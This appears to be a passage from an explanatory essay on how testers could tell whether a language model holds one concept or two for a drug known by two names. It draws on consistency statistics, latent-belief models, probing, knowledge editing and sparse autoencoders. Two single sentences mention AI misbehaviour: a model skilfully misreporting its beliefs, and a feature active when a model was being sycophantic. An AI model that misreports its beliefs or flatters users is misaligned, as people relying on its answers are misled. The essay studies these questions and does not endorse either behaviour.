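Changing the name adds 2 points of conflict in model A, with a standard error of 2.4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. In model B it adds 29 points, nearly ten times the standard error of 2.9, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Model A may still treat the names slightly differently. The 95% interval for its difference runs from about −3 to 7 points. The tester would need about 2,260 pairs in each condition for a 2-point difference to be twice its standard error.

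These figures are also valid only if the pairs are independent. If the tester wrote 40 questions and reworded each ten times, the versions of one question might tend to conflict together. In the worst case, she has only 40 independent observations, and every standard error is about three times as large. Model B's difference would still be about three standard errors from zero.

### What the extra conflict measures

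For a single question, let p be the probability that the model says yes when the question uses "paracetamol", and q the probability when it uses "acetaminophen", both averaged over a large set of wordings. If the tester draws wordings at random, the extra conflict is the rate for mixed pairs minus the average rate for same-name pairs:

> p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The design measures the average squared gap between the model's yes rates under the two names. For model B, this average is 0.29, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 54 percentage points.

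If she adds the error model behind the earlier likelihood calculation, she can also correct for conflicts that errors hide. A same-name conflict rate of 12% implies that each answer has about a 6.4% chance of reversing the model's underlying attitude. Each question on which the attitudes differ then raises the expected number of conflicts by only 0.76, so an extra 29 points implies that they differ on about 38% of questions.

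Under the formula, one concept can also produce extra conflict. The earlier model that answered wrongly 5% of the time under one name and 30% under the other has a gap of 0.25 between its yes rates, which adds about 6 percentage points of conflict. The tester can spot this by looking at the same-name rates separately, which here would be 9.5% for the first name and 42% for the second.

The error rates for two names are likely to differ when one is obscure. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) provides a real baseline for inconsistency about a single name. The researchers asked 36 models what they knew about 136 named entities, using four wordings, and judged whether each model recognised the name. Any two wordings led to the same verdict on 90–91% of records, so the invented rate of 12% is plausible, although recognising a name is a different task from answering a yes-or-no question.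 Most disagreements involved names that a model only just recognised or only just failed to recognise.

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, changed only the name in factual questions, using the alternative titles that redirect readers to a Wikipedia article. Pythia-12B, an older open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but said Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, was an actor. In a preliminary check of this model, one answer was right and the other wrong in 23.7% of pairs. The paper's consistency analysis compares names within one wording at a time, so it doesn't measure how often answers change when the name stays the same, and a tester has no such rate to subtract from the 23.7%.

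Their results suggest another control, though. Across 13 models, answers changed least between spelling variants and more between alternative names or abbreviations, and a second set of wordings gave much the same pattern. Few people would say a model has two concepts of J. M. Coetzee because its answers change when his initials are written without full stops. We can therefore use conflicts between spellings to estimate how much an unusual string of letters affects the answers of a model that has one concept. Alternative names affect answers more, but a model that has never connected "Jack Back" with anybody may be guessing from the sound of the name.

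*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* compares how much a model's answers vary when a question is repeated with how much they change when its framing, rather than a name, is changed. Models repeatedly estimated the probability that a patient had some condition, first without and then with a note that the squared error of their estimate would determine their score. The note moved the estimates of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 by no more than repetition did. Llama 4 Scout's repeated estimates had an average standard deviation of about 0.10, so two of them would typically differ by about 0.14. Its estimates with the note differed from the originals by 0.22.

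### When does a number measure a belief?

Counting conflicts doesn't reveal what the model believes. A more ambitious approach is to estimate the belief behind a set of answers, then check whether one belief can explain the answers under both names. The tester first needs criteria for what counts as an estimate of belief.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* proposes two conditions. The first is sufficiency, which the earlier example of a hundred patients tested: a model's decisions should reveal nothing about who is ill that its reported probability leaves out. The second is that the reported probability should guide action. Let q_a(p) be the probability that the model takes action a when it reports p, and let d_a be how much better that action is if the patient is ill than if the patient is well. Then for any p lower than p′:

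> Σ q_a(p) d_a ≤ Σ q_a(p′) d_a

If the only choice is whether to treat, this means the model never becomes less likely to treat as its reported probability of illness rises. An agent that reported random numbers and acted at random would satisfy the sufficiency condition, because its actions would carry no information about the patient.

Both conditions follow from a weak standard of rationality. The agent must tend to choose actions with higher expected utility, but it can choose partly at random or lean towards a default, and nobody has to know what its utilities are. The only strict requirement is that its utilities depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. If they could depend on anything else in the patient's record, any behaviour would count as rational, because an agent that treated one patient and not another could value treating the first. Similarly, an interpreter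 who posits a new concept for every prompt can make any set of answers count as rational.

The paper proves that when both conditions hold, an agent of roughly this kind that really held the reported belief could have produced the same data. This does not prove that the model holds the belief, because a model that skilfully misreported its beliefs could also meet both conditions.

None of the 16 combinations of model and diagnosis task fully satisfied the sufficiency condition. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, and by about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning. Only one combination clearly violated the condition on action. The conditions also differ from coherence between probabilities, because models that did well on them did not always report probabilities that fitted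 together.

### One hidden belief behind sixteen answers

If a single reported probability doesn't fully capture a model's belief, the tester can infer that belief from many answers. Smolin and Wilder treat a model's degree of belief as a hidden variable that each answer reflects imperfectly. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

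For each case they collected 16 outputs: one numerical probability, two ratings on five-point scales, and 13 decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One decision was requested without any rule for making it. The other 12 presented the same four trade-offs in three framings: a probability above which to act, a bet, and a statement of how much worse one mistake was than the other. For example, a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise is worth taking when the probability is above 20%, so it matches an instruction to screen above 20%.

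Let zᵢ be the model's hidden degree of belief in case i. For a yes-or-no decision j, with aᵢⱼ = 1 when the model acts, the main equation is:

> logit Pr(aᵢⱼ = 1) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(zᵢ), with βⱼ > 0

Here logit(z) is the log-odds, ln[z/(1 − z)], βⱼ is how sharply the decision responds to the belief, and αⱼ is how readily the model acts. With α = 1.4 and β = 2, a model that is 50% sure of the disease recommends screening 80% of the time, and one that is 10% sure recommends it 5% of the time. A model that is about 33% sure recommends it half the time.

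The reported probability has its own equation:

> reported probability ~ Beta(zᵢφ, (1 − zᵢ)φ)

This is a distribution over values between 0 and 1 whose average is zᵢ, and a larger φ means less scatter. A similar equation describes the ratings, and the program also estimates how beliefs are spread across cases.

Without restrictions, a hidden number could fit any set of answers, for example by encoding the model's 16 answers one by one in its decimal digits. Smolin and Wilder prevent this in several ways. A stronger belief must always make the corresponding action more likely. The values of α and β for each question must be the same in every case. The outputs must be independent once z is fixed, so z has to account for whatever they have in common. The reported probability ties z to the ordinary scale from 0 to 1. Finally, the fitted equations must predict answers that weren't used to fit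 them.

For that last test, they inferred z in new cases from the three probability judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. The score was how often the predictions ranked two cases in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60–90% of the variance in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

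A harder test used kinds of question that the program had never seen. Here one α and one β served all the framings, and the instructed threshold τⱼ entered the equation directly:

> logit Pr(aᵢⱼ = 1) = α + β[logit(zᵢ) − logit(τⱼ)]

For the strongest models, the predictions remained accurate when the researchers fitted the equation to two of the three framings, or two of the three domains, and tested it on the remaining one. The predictions lost much more accuracy for weaker models. The best models' reported probabilities also summarised their beliefs well, since these alone gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of answers.

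The fitted equations can allow for some inconsistency. Suppose a model's belief is 25% and it follows an instruction to screen above 20%, but refuses the equivalent bet. Its answers conflict, yet a single belief predicts both if the model bets only above 30%. Weaker models often did need a higher degree of belief before they would bet. The main equation gives each question its own α, so a higher threshold for betting is treated as a stable feature of the question instead of a change in belief.

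Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one. In all 27 combinations of model and domain, the predictions were almost the same as with one. This is some reassurance that their procedure doesn't automatically favor extra variables. It isn't evidence against separate concepts, because the experiment never used a second name for the patient or the player.

Their branching experiment, with five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases and five answers after each piece, showed more variation between runs. For Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, about half of the variance in the probabilities for a given case came from which reasoning the model had sampled. A tester who samples one piece of reasoning and asks 25 times after it therefore learns much less than if she asked once after each of 25 pieces. If the share is exactly half, the variance of her average is 13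 times as large.

Same-name conflicts may not always be errors. A model that reasons to different conclusions in two conversations may report its belief correctly in both.

### One belief or one for each name?

Smolin and Wilder don't use their method to count concepts, but a tester could extend it. She would replace the 500 patients with 500 claims about the drug, such as that it can damage the liver or that it reduces fever, and collect the 16 outputs for each claim under each name. She could then compare two hypotheses:

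If the model has one hidden belief about claim i, all 32 outputs for that claim depend on zᵢ. If it has two, the outputs that use "paracetamol" depend on xᵢ, and those that use "acetaminophen" depend on yᵢ.

The hypothesis with two beliefs will always fit the existing answers at least as well as the hypothesis with one, so she should compare how well they predict new answers. She could predict a model's answers to new claims about acetaminophen, once from its other answers about acetaminophen and once from an equal number of its answers about paracetamol. The scores below are invented, and 0.5 again means guessing.

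| Imagined model | Predicted from the same name | Predicted from the other name | Natural interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherent, names connected | 0.92 | 0.91 | One belief per claim |
| Coherent, names not connected | 0.92 | 0.60 | One belief per claim for each name |
| Incoherent | 0.58 | 0.57 | No conclusion |

An ordinary consistency test would lead the tester to conclude that the incoherent model has two concepts. Measuring the model's inconsistency first shows the tester that its answers are too erratic to support a conclusion.

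The method also removes some systematic inconsistency, which repeating the questions could not do. If the habit of reassuring anyone who says "acetaminophen" is equally strong for every claim, it changes only the α of each question that uses the name. The model still ranks the claims in the same order, so its answers about paracetamol still predict its answers about acetaminophen. If the model had separate beliefs about the two names, the order could change, and it might be most confident about liver damage under one name and about fever relief under the other. But a habit that applies only to alarming claims would also change the order, and the tester could mistake it for a second set of beliefs.

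She would need to check the method on pairs of names already known to mean the same drug or different drugs. Two hidden beliefs should predict the model's answers much better than one for paracetamol and ibuprofen, which are different drugs, and no better for "amoxicillin" and its older British spelling "amoxycillin". Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used a similar check in a different experiment. They had models choose between imaginary drugs with four attributes each, such as safety and efficacy, and fitted a simple rule to the choices. When they replaced one attribute with the thickness of the label's border, the border was the main reason for a choice, according to the rule, only about 1% of the time.

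Different reasoning could also produce two hidden beliefs. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions based on answers that followed the same reasoning with predictions based on answers that followed different reasoning. The same reasoning generally gave better predictions, sometimes by a wide margin, though all the answers concerned one patient under one description. The tester would have to sample several pieces of reasoning under each name and show that the hidden beliefs differ more between names than between pieces of reasoning under the same name.

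Real results may also fall between the first two rows of the table. Nishida and colleagues counted how often names appeared in some models' training text. They found that accuracy under an alternative name usually rose with the total number of mentions of the person or thing under all its names, even after they controlled for how common that alternative name was. The correlations were small, but they suggest that facts learned under one name help somewhat under another. In the extended method, the two hidden beliefs would then be correlated but not equal. That correlation can take any value between zero and one, and the fitted equations supply no cut-off for deciding whether the model has one concept or two.

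### How much of the circle remains?

To get around the circularity, the tester can first estimate the model's consistency from answers that all use one name, and then decide whether the other name expresses the same concept. This assumes that a repeated name expresses the same concept each time, and the Paderewski case shows that it may not.

Suppose a model has two concepts of the drug and either name can trigger either concept. It uses the first concept for a fraction s of questions about paracetamol and a fraction t of questions about acetaminophen. If its attitudes under the two concepts conflict on half of the questions, and it makes no errors, changing the name raises the conflict rate by ½(s − t)². With s = 0.9 and t = 0.1, the increase is 32 percentage points. With s and t both at 0.5, the increase is zero, but 25% of same-name pairs conflict, and the tester will wrongly attribute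 all of these conflicts to error. So when the assumption fails, she is likely to miss a concept that the model has, and she has much less reason to worry about counting one that it doesn't have.

An interpreter who posits a new concept for every prompt can still accept all the data by attributing even the 12% of conflicts within one name to differences between concepts. But she has to explain why changing the name adds 29 points in model B and almost nothing in model A. The obvious explanation is that model B's concepts fall into two groups, one for each name, which is close to the tester's conclusion.

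The restrictions on the hidden belief bring back an assumption of rationality, since they require a model to act more readily as its belief grows stronger. Unlike the premise of the original consistency test, this assumption can be tested, because the predictions will be poor if a model doesn't behave this way, as happened with the weaker models.

Good predictions don't prove that the hidden number is a belief. Freedman and Toni's rule predicted 80.4% of models' choices on new problems, but the attribute a model named as most important matched the one in the rule only 61% of the time. So a model's choices can follow a simple pattern that the model doesn't report accurately. The hidden number in the drug test might, for instance, track how alarming a claim sounds. Smolin and Wilder can partly answer this, because their strongest models acted at roughly the thresholds they were given (5%, 10%,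 20% and 33%), and there is no particular reason to expect a measure of alarm to match those.

The most serious gap is that the restrictions govern how answers depend on a hidden belief but don't limit how one model's hidden beliefs may differ between the two names. A model with one fragmented concept can be coherent under each name if it uses a different fragment for each. Such a model would produce the same 29 points of extra conflict as model B and the same scores as the second row of the imagined results.

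To infer two concepts from two beliefs, the tester therefore still has to assume that this agent would not hold conflicting attitudes to a single thought, so the inference remains circular at this step. Measuring the model's coherence under each name makes the assumption more credible, because consistency everywhere else is some reason to expect consistency here. But that generalisation clearly fails for a fragmented agent, and more answers of the same kind can't show whether the model is fragmented.

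For some purposes this doesn't matter. A hospital can tell from the predictions whether a model's answers about paracetamol are a guide to its answers about acetaminophen, without deciding whether the model has two concepts.

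## Can concepts be told apart from a model's internals, without assuming it is coherent?

A model with two concepts of a drug can give the same answers as a model with one fragmented concept, but the models may differ internally. In the model with two concepts, "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" might produce separate internal states, each connected to its own facts. In the model with one fragmented concept, both names might produce the same state, and the wording of the question would determine which fact about the liver the model retrieved. An interpreter who could detect this difference wouldn't need to assume that the model is rational, but she would need some other account of when two internal states count as the same concept.

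### Counting concepts without rationality

Frege and Evans counted ways of thinking by what a rational person could believe, but the American philosopher Jerry Fodor counted symbols. He held that people think in an inner language and that a concept is a symbol in it. Symbols differ in form, as written words differ in shape, and mental processes respond only to the form. On this view, Peter has two concepts of Paderewski because he has two inner symbols for him, though he pronounces them the same way. Two of a model's features would be one concept if later processing treated them as the same symbol.

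In an ordinary computer program, the programmer decides which patterns count as the same symbol, but nobody decides this for a neural network. As Millière and Buckner explain, a network spreads its representations over many units and has no built-in means of handling discrete symbols. An interpreter who follows Fodor therefore has to work out from the network's processing which differences in form matter.

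The philosopher François Recanati compares concepts to files. A thinker opens a file on a thing when she has some way of getting information about it, and stores what she learns that way in the file. The woman from the lift has one file for the neighbour she meets and another for the novelist she reads. If she discovers that they are the same person, she can link the files, so that information passes between them, or merge them into one. On this view, two features in a model would be one concept if whatever the model learned through one was available through the other without the model having to rely on a belief that what they represent is the same thing.

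Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye individuate concepts by origin, meaning the occasion when someone introduced the concept and the chain of use that followed. Sasha's "ketchup" and "catsup" plausibly have one origin, so he would have one concept even though he can't tell. Two features would be one concept if the model acquired both from text that traces back to a single introduction, but its internal activity wouldn't reveal this. If British and American pharmacists introduced their names for the painkiller independently, a model could have two concepts of it while treating the names identically.

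For Ruth Millikan, to have a concept of a substance is to be able to recognise it again in different guises and to combine what one learns about it each time. The concept is of whichever substance evolution or learning shaped this ability to recognise. On this account, two features in a model would be one concept if training had shaped them to work together to recognise the same substance and combine information about it. They would still be one concept if they sometimes failed to do this, just as a smoke alarm with a flat battery is still for detecting smoke, so a model could have one concept and contradict itself.

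None of these theories requires the model to be consistent, but they can imply different numbers of concepts. Suppose the model has two separate states for the drug, and information always passes from one to the other. Recanati would count two linked files, whereas on Millikan's account the states might be parts of one ability. If a hospital wants to know whether the model will apply a warning about paracetamol to acetaminophen, the answer depends on how the states work, so symbols, files and functions are more relevant than the origins of the names.

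### Does one state serve both names?

An interpreter first has to show that a state represents the drug at all. Chalmers finds two kinds of principle in most theories of what mental states represent. The first is an information principle, on which a state represents a thing if it correlates with that thing under the relevant conditions, such as those of training. The second is a use principle, on which a state represents a thing if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at that thing. The information principle seems to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while the use principle often does not determine what a state represents. Philosophers increasingly combine the two.

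Millière and Buckner describe experiments that test both conditions. A model that completes "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" may represent the subject as plural. To test whether the model's internal activity contains this information, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from that activity whether the subject is singular or plural, then try it on new sentences. To test whether the model uses the information, they erase what the probe relies on and see whether the model starts to choose the wrong verb.

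A tester can adapt this to the drug's two names.

1. She trains a probe to tell questions about paracetamol from questions about ibuprofen, without ever showing it the word "acetaminophen".
2. She tries the same probe on questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen. If it still works, the states that the two names produce have something in common that distinguishes this drug from another painkiller.
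3. She erases what they have in common and asks about the liver under each name. If the model's answers get worse under both names, and its answers about ibuprofen don't, it was using something shared.

The comparison between names is essential because two concepts of one drug both represent that drug, so two entirely separate states could each satisfy the information and use conditions.

A working probe is weak evidence by itself, because it may have learned something other than the drug's identity. For example, ibuprofen reduces inflammation and paracetamol mostly doesn't, so the probe might detect talk of inflammation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate three kinds of claim that interpretability researchers tend to conflate: that a state correlates with a behaviour, that changing the state changes the behaviour, and that on one particular occasion a different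 state would have produced a different answer. Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't establish a stronger one. Even a successful erasure shows only what happens on the prompts tested, and it doesn't show that the erased state is the only one involved.

Millière and Buckner also suggest how to examine a mistake. If the model produces a plural verb for a singular subject, researchers can check whether the probe classifies the subject as plural, and whether correcting the internal state corrects the verb. In the same way, if a model answers that acetaminophen can't damage the liver, a tester can check whether its internal state still encodes the danger. If it does, the error probably arose between that state and the answer, and the tester has less reason to posit a second concept.

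### Changing a fact under one name

Suppose a tester alters a model so that it says paracetamol first went on sale in Norway, then asks it where acetaminophen first went on sale. If the model uses the same stored facts for both names, it should answer Norway again.

Chalmers describes an experiment with such edits. Researchers gave a model called GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", corrupted its internal activity for the tower's name, and restored parts of the original activity to see which brought back "Paris". Certain activity in a middle layer mattered most, apart from the last steps before the output. When they altered that layer so that the model answered "Rome", it also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. That looks like a change of belief, but the edited model didn't continue "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers adds that the method seems sensitive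 to words rather than concepts, since it handles "cheese" and the French "fromage" separately.

Later experiments measured how often edits carry over from one language to another. In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) replaced correct answers with false ones in one language and looked for the same false answers in 12 others. When the multilingual model BLOOM answered a question correctly in one language, it also did so in a language with a different script 36% of the time on average, but an edit carried over only 8.4% of the time. So the model apparently stores many facts more than once, separately for different languages. Three editing methods gave closely correlated results, which makes it less likely that one faulty method produced the gap.

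Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, found a similar pattern in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. On one set of facts, English edits made with the most successful of their three methods left the new answer more probable than the old one in 97% of cases in English and 90% in German, but only 54–59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. More than half of the edits therefore had some effect even in distant languages, but the measure is lenient because the new answer needn't be the one the model gives.

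They also worked out where an edit gets lost. One of the methods, ROME, treats a layer as a memory in which the state for a subject, called a key, retrieves a value that encodes the answer. Let r₁ be the change that an English edit makes to the value, and r₂ the change that the same fact would need in Hindi. The Hindi key receives αr₁, where α is 1 if it triggers the edit as strongly as the English key does. If γr₁ is the part of r₂ that lies along r₁, and r⊥ is the part perpendicular to it, then:

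> ‖r₂ − αr₁‖² / ‖r₁‖² = (γ − α)² + ‖r⊥‖² / ‖r₁‖²

The left side measures how far the English edit falls short of the edit required for Hindi. For Hindi, α averaged 0.025, so the edit barely reached the Hindi key. But the edit's direction was a bigger problem than its strength. At the average values, the perpendicular part contributes about 0.81, while (γ − α)² is about 0.04. Even if the edit had reached the Hindi key at full strength, it would have pushed the value in the wrong direction.

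Verma and colleagues then trained the model to represent the same fact more similarly across languages. For Hindi, α rose from 0.025 to 0.618, but the success rate of ROME's edits hardly changed, going from 49.6% to 50.2%. For German, the success rate fell from 72.6% to 61.2%. Making two states more alike therefore doesn't guarantee that a change to one carries over to the other.

Other results are mixed. *CLM-Bench* (2026) reports that Chinese and English edits are largely independent and combine without interfering. This result is based on one layer and one class of methods. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) finds that edits made with a method called LangEdit can carry over to languages that received no edits. If transfer depends on the method, a failed transfer may be better evidence about the editing method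 than about the model's concepts.

Verma and colleagues similarly note that their results don't rule out shared representations, and that the layer where a method writes a fact need not be where the model stores it. An edit might change only how the model gets from an English word to an answer, and leave a shared store of facts untouched. Part of r₂ presumably also reflects the difference between producing a Hindi word and producing an English one, which would exist however the model represented the subject. Testing an edit with two English names for a drug avoids this second problem, because the answer is the same word in both cases.

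If an edit carries over, the model may still have two concepts and infer the new fact by recalling that paracetamol is acetaminophen. To check, the tester could first edit the model to deny that the drugs are the same. If the Norwegian claim still carries over, the model probably didn't need that belief to make the connection, provided the first edit really removed it.

### Vehicles and concepts

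Suppose the tester finds two states for the drug, and editing one leaves the other unchanged. A critic can accept this and still deny that the model has two concepts, because the number of internal states may not match the number of concepts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that researchers use "feature" both for a component of a model, such as a direction in its activity, and for what that component represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the component a vehicle and what it represents its content.

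One concept can have many vehicles, the internal states that carry it. A language model processes a sentence in dozens of layers, and its pattern of activity for a drug changes from layer to layer, but nobody would count a new concept for each layer. One vehicle can also serve several concepts, as when a single unit responds to unrelated things. Some features may not be concepts at all. Chalmers mentions one labelled "sycophancy", which became active when a model was being sycophantic. That doesn't show the model was using the concept of sycophancy, since it's possible to flatter without thinking about flattery.

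The critic can accept that vehicles are relevant. Fodor and Recanati both treat a concept as a kind of vehicle. But they count types of vehicle, so we need a rule for when two states belong to the same type, and the most popular tool for finding features doesn't supply one.

### Why features split

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a long list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe it in two steps. If x is the model's state:

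> f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
>
> x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here f(x) lists how active each feature is, and σ sets most of the entries to zero. The matrices W and the vectors b are numbers that the autoencoder learns. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's state space, and x̂ is the state rebuilt from the active features. Training minimises:

> ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x))

The first part is the error in rebuilding the state. S(f(x)) penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Chalmers discusses an autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet that had 34 million features, of which about 100 were active at a time. One feature responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and sometimes to other bridges. When researchers amplified it, the model talked obsessively about the Golden Gate Bridge.

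Researchers choose the length of the list, and their choice affects which features they find. Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, with lists of 768 to 98,304 features. They then moved individual features from a longer list into a shorter one. Some features made the rebuilt states more accurate because they added information the shorter list had missed. Others made the states less accurate because the shorter list already covered the same information in another form. Some of these were narrower versions of a broad feature. In an earlier study, a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into three in a larger autoencoder, including one for letters and one for digits.

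The penalty on active features helps explain this. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A list of six features could have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square would activate two. A list of nine could have one for each combination of colour and shape, so a blue square would activate only one. If S counts active features, the longer list reduces the penalty for a blue square from 2λ to λ, although the network hasn't changed.

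The same thing could happen with drug names. Suppose a model has separate directions for the painkiller, British text and American text. A short list would contain these three features, and each mention of the drug would activate two. A longer list could include "the painkiller in British text" and "the painkiller in American text". An interpreter would probably label these "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen", and might conclude that the model has two concepts. But the model still has a single direction for the drug, and the penalty produced the split.

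Comparing the directions of the two features wouldn't settle whether they count as one concept or two. If the three original directions are perpendicular and equally long, the combined features have a cosine similarity of 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. To match features between autoencoders, Leask and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for another model. A tester who used these thresholds to count concepts would find two concepts at 0.7 and one at 0.4.

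Taking the features apart may help. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first and found that many of them were combinations. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, Germany, space, and words that start with a capital E. The last component shows that a feature can mix a thing with the spelling of its name. A tester could check whether the "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" features share a component for the drug. But the second autoencoder explained only about 55% of the variation in the features it analysed, so it could miss or misdescribe a shared component.

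Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size of autoencoder gives a complete list of features that can't be broken down further, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task. They studied only two small models and leave open whether a different method could find such a list. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list further problems, including duplicated features and features that change when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random start.

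Williams and colleagues question whether we should expect a model to have one correct decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating only one as the real level of explanation, and a model may likewise have several useful decompositions. Joshi and colleagues compare features to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. The distinctions an interpreter can draw depend on what she does to the model, and her evidence will usually fit several hypotheses. Joshi and colleagues connect this problem to Quine and Davidson, whose interpreters faced it when interpreting behaviour.

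### Is causal role enough?

To decide whether a split matters, the tester has to look at how the model uses each feature. She might replace the activity of the "acetaminophen" feature with that of the "paracetamol" feature while the model answers a question. If the only effect is that the model writes the other name in its reply, she has no reason to count a second concept, but she might have one if its answer about the liver changes. The liver presumably matters more than the spelling because it concerns what the model concludes about the drug. But then she is sorting features by their role in reasoning, which is close to what Frege and Evans did. And the swap has only reproduced the original conflicting answers by changing the model's internals, so either a second concept or a quirk could still explain them.

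A defender of the internal approach can reply that the causal roles of a model's states, meaning what produces each state and what it produces, are enough to tell the model's concepts apart. We can describe how a state leads a model to call a drug safe without asking whether that conclusion is reasonable, just as we can trace how a faulty switch turns on the wrong light. On this view, the tester could count the model's concepts however irrational the model was.

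The reply is right about description, but counting concepts also requires a standard for which differences in causal role matter. If every difference made a new concept, no model could have one concept under two names, since the names themselves have different effects. Rationality would provide a standard, and so would function. Millière and Buckner explain that philosophers use function to distinguish a representation's errors from its proper use, by asking what evolution or learning selected it to do. By this standard, a difference between the names would count towards a second concept only if it was part of what training had selected the states to do.

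This avoids assuming that the model is rational but is hard to apply to language models. If a state's function comes from training to predict text, a reassuring "no" after "acetaminophen" may be what training selected, because the sources that use that name may also be reassuring. Millière and Buckner cite Mollo and Millière, who argue, much like Hofweber and colleagues, that later training on human preferences can give internal states the function of representing the world. The reassuring "no" would then be a malfunction, and the model could have one concept. To use this argument, a tester would need to know both what the later training rewarded and how the states work now.

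### Ottawa inside, Toronto outside

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, describe a case in which a model's answer doesn't match its internal activity. They asked LLaMA2-7B in Chinese for the capital of Canada and read its intermediate states with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step early to see which words each layer favours. The middle layers favoured the English word "Ottawa", but the model answered with the Chinese name for Toronto.

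Across many facts and languages, the model's middle-layer states for a question in English and its translation were very similar (cosine similarity around 0.8). To test whether this similarity came from the kind of question, its answer or both, Wang and colleagues also compared questions about different countries, such as the capital of Canada in one language and the capital of Spain in another. From about layer 12, the states for different countries grew less alike, while those for the same fact stayed similar until about layer 28. The model then shifted to the language of the question, and many of its mistakes arose at this stage.

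The internal evidence suggests that the model thinks of Canada and its capital in the same way in English and Chinese, but fails to put the answer into Chinese. A tester who saw only the answers might instead suspect that it thinks of one of them differently in each language. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that models retrieve facts through mechanisms centred on English and then translate them. In an example from *PolyFact* (2026), a model asked a question in Spanish retrieves "London" but fails to produce "Londres". Pierre, by contrast, could use both names but didn't know that they stood for one city.

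The logit lens shows only that the middle layers favour a word. Wang and colleagues also built a shortcut around the final layers, which made the model's answers more accurate and more consistent between languages. This is better evidence that the middle layers contain usable information about the answer, and it doesn't require assuming that the model is rational, but it comes from small, older models. The shared states in LLaMA2 also lean heavily towards English, so the model might be translating the question into English words rather than using a concept that belongs to no language. Fodor could count that as a single concept, because questions in both languages would lead to the same symbol.

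An interpreter could still insist that the final layers contain the model's real view in Chinese and that "Ottawa" was a passing association. The tester could respond by asking in Chinese which river runs past the capital. If the model names the Ottawa River, the state in the middle layers guides more than one answer, and "Toronto" looks like a slip. This is evidence about the state's causal role, but the tester is still using some charity, because she favours the interpretation on which more of the model's answers fit together. She relies on coherence among several related answers, but doesn't have to assume that the model never contradicts itself about the claim in dispute.

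The same methods could separate explanations of a conflict about paracetamol and acetaminophen that look alike from the outside.

| What the tester finds inside | Effect of an edit made under one name | Natural interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate states for the drug | Stays with that name | Two concepts |
| Separate states, connected by a belief that the drugs are the same | Carries over when the model uses that belief | Two linked concepts |
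| One state for the drug, but the name affects which facts the model retrieves | Stays with that name | One fragmented concept |
| One state and one set of facts, but a late step changes some answers | Carries over, unless the late step hides it | One concept and a systematic error |

An edit that affects only one name is consistent with both two concepts and fragmentation, so the tester also needs the probe and the erasure to find out whether the names share a state for the drug. Even then, the boundary between two concepts and fragmentation may be unclear. When a model reads "acetaminophen", its internal state reflects the word as well as the drug, so the states for the two names will never match completely. Suppose they share half of their structure, and the model uses the shared half for questions about fever and the rest for questions about the liver. A Fregean and a defender of fragmentation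 could agree on every measurement, and the Fregean could still call the result two overlapping concepts while the defender of fragmentation called it one divided concept.
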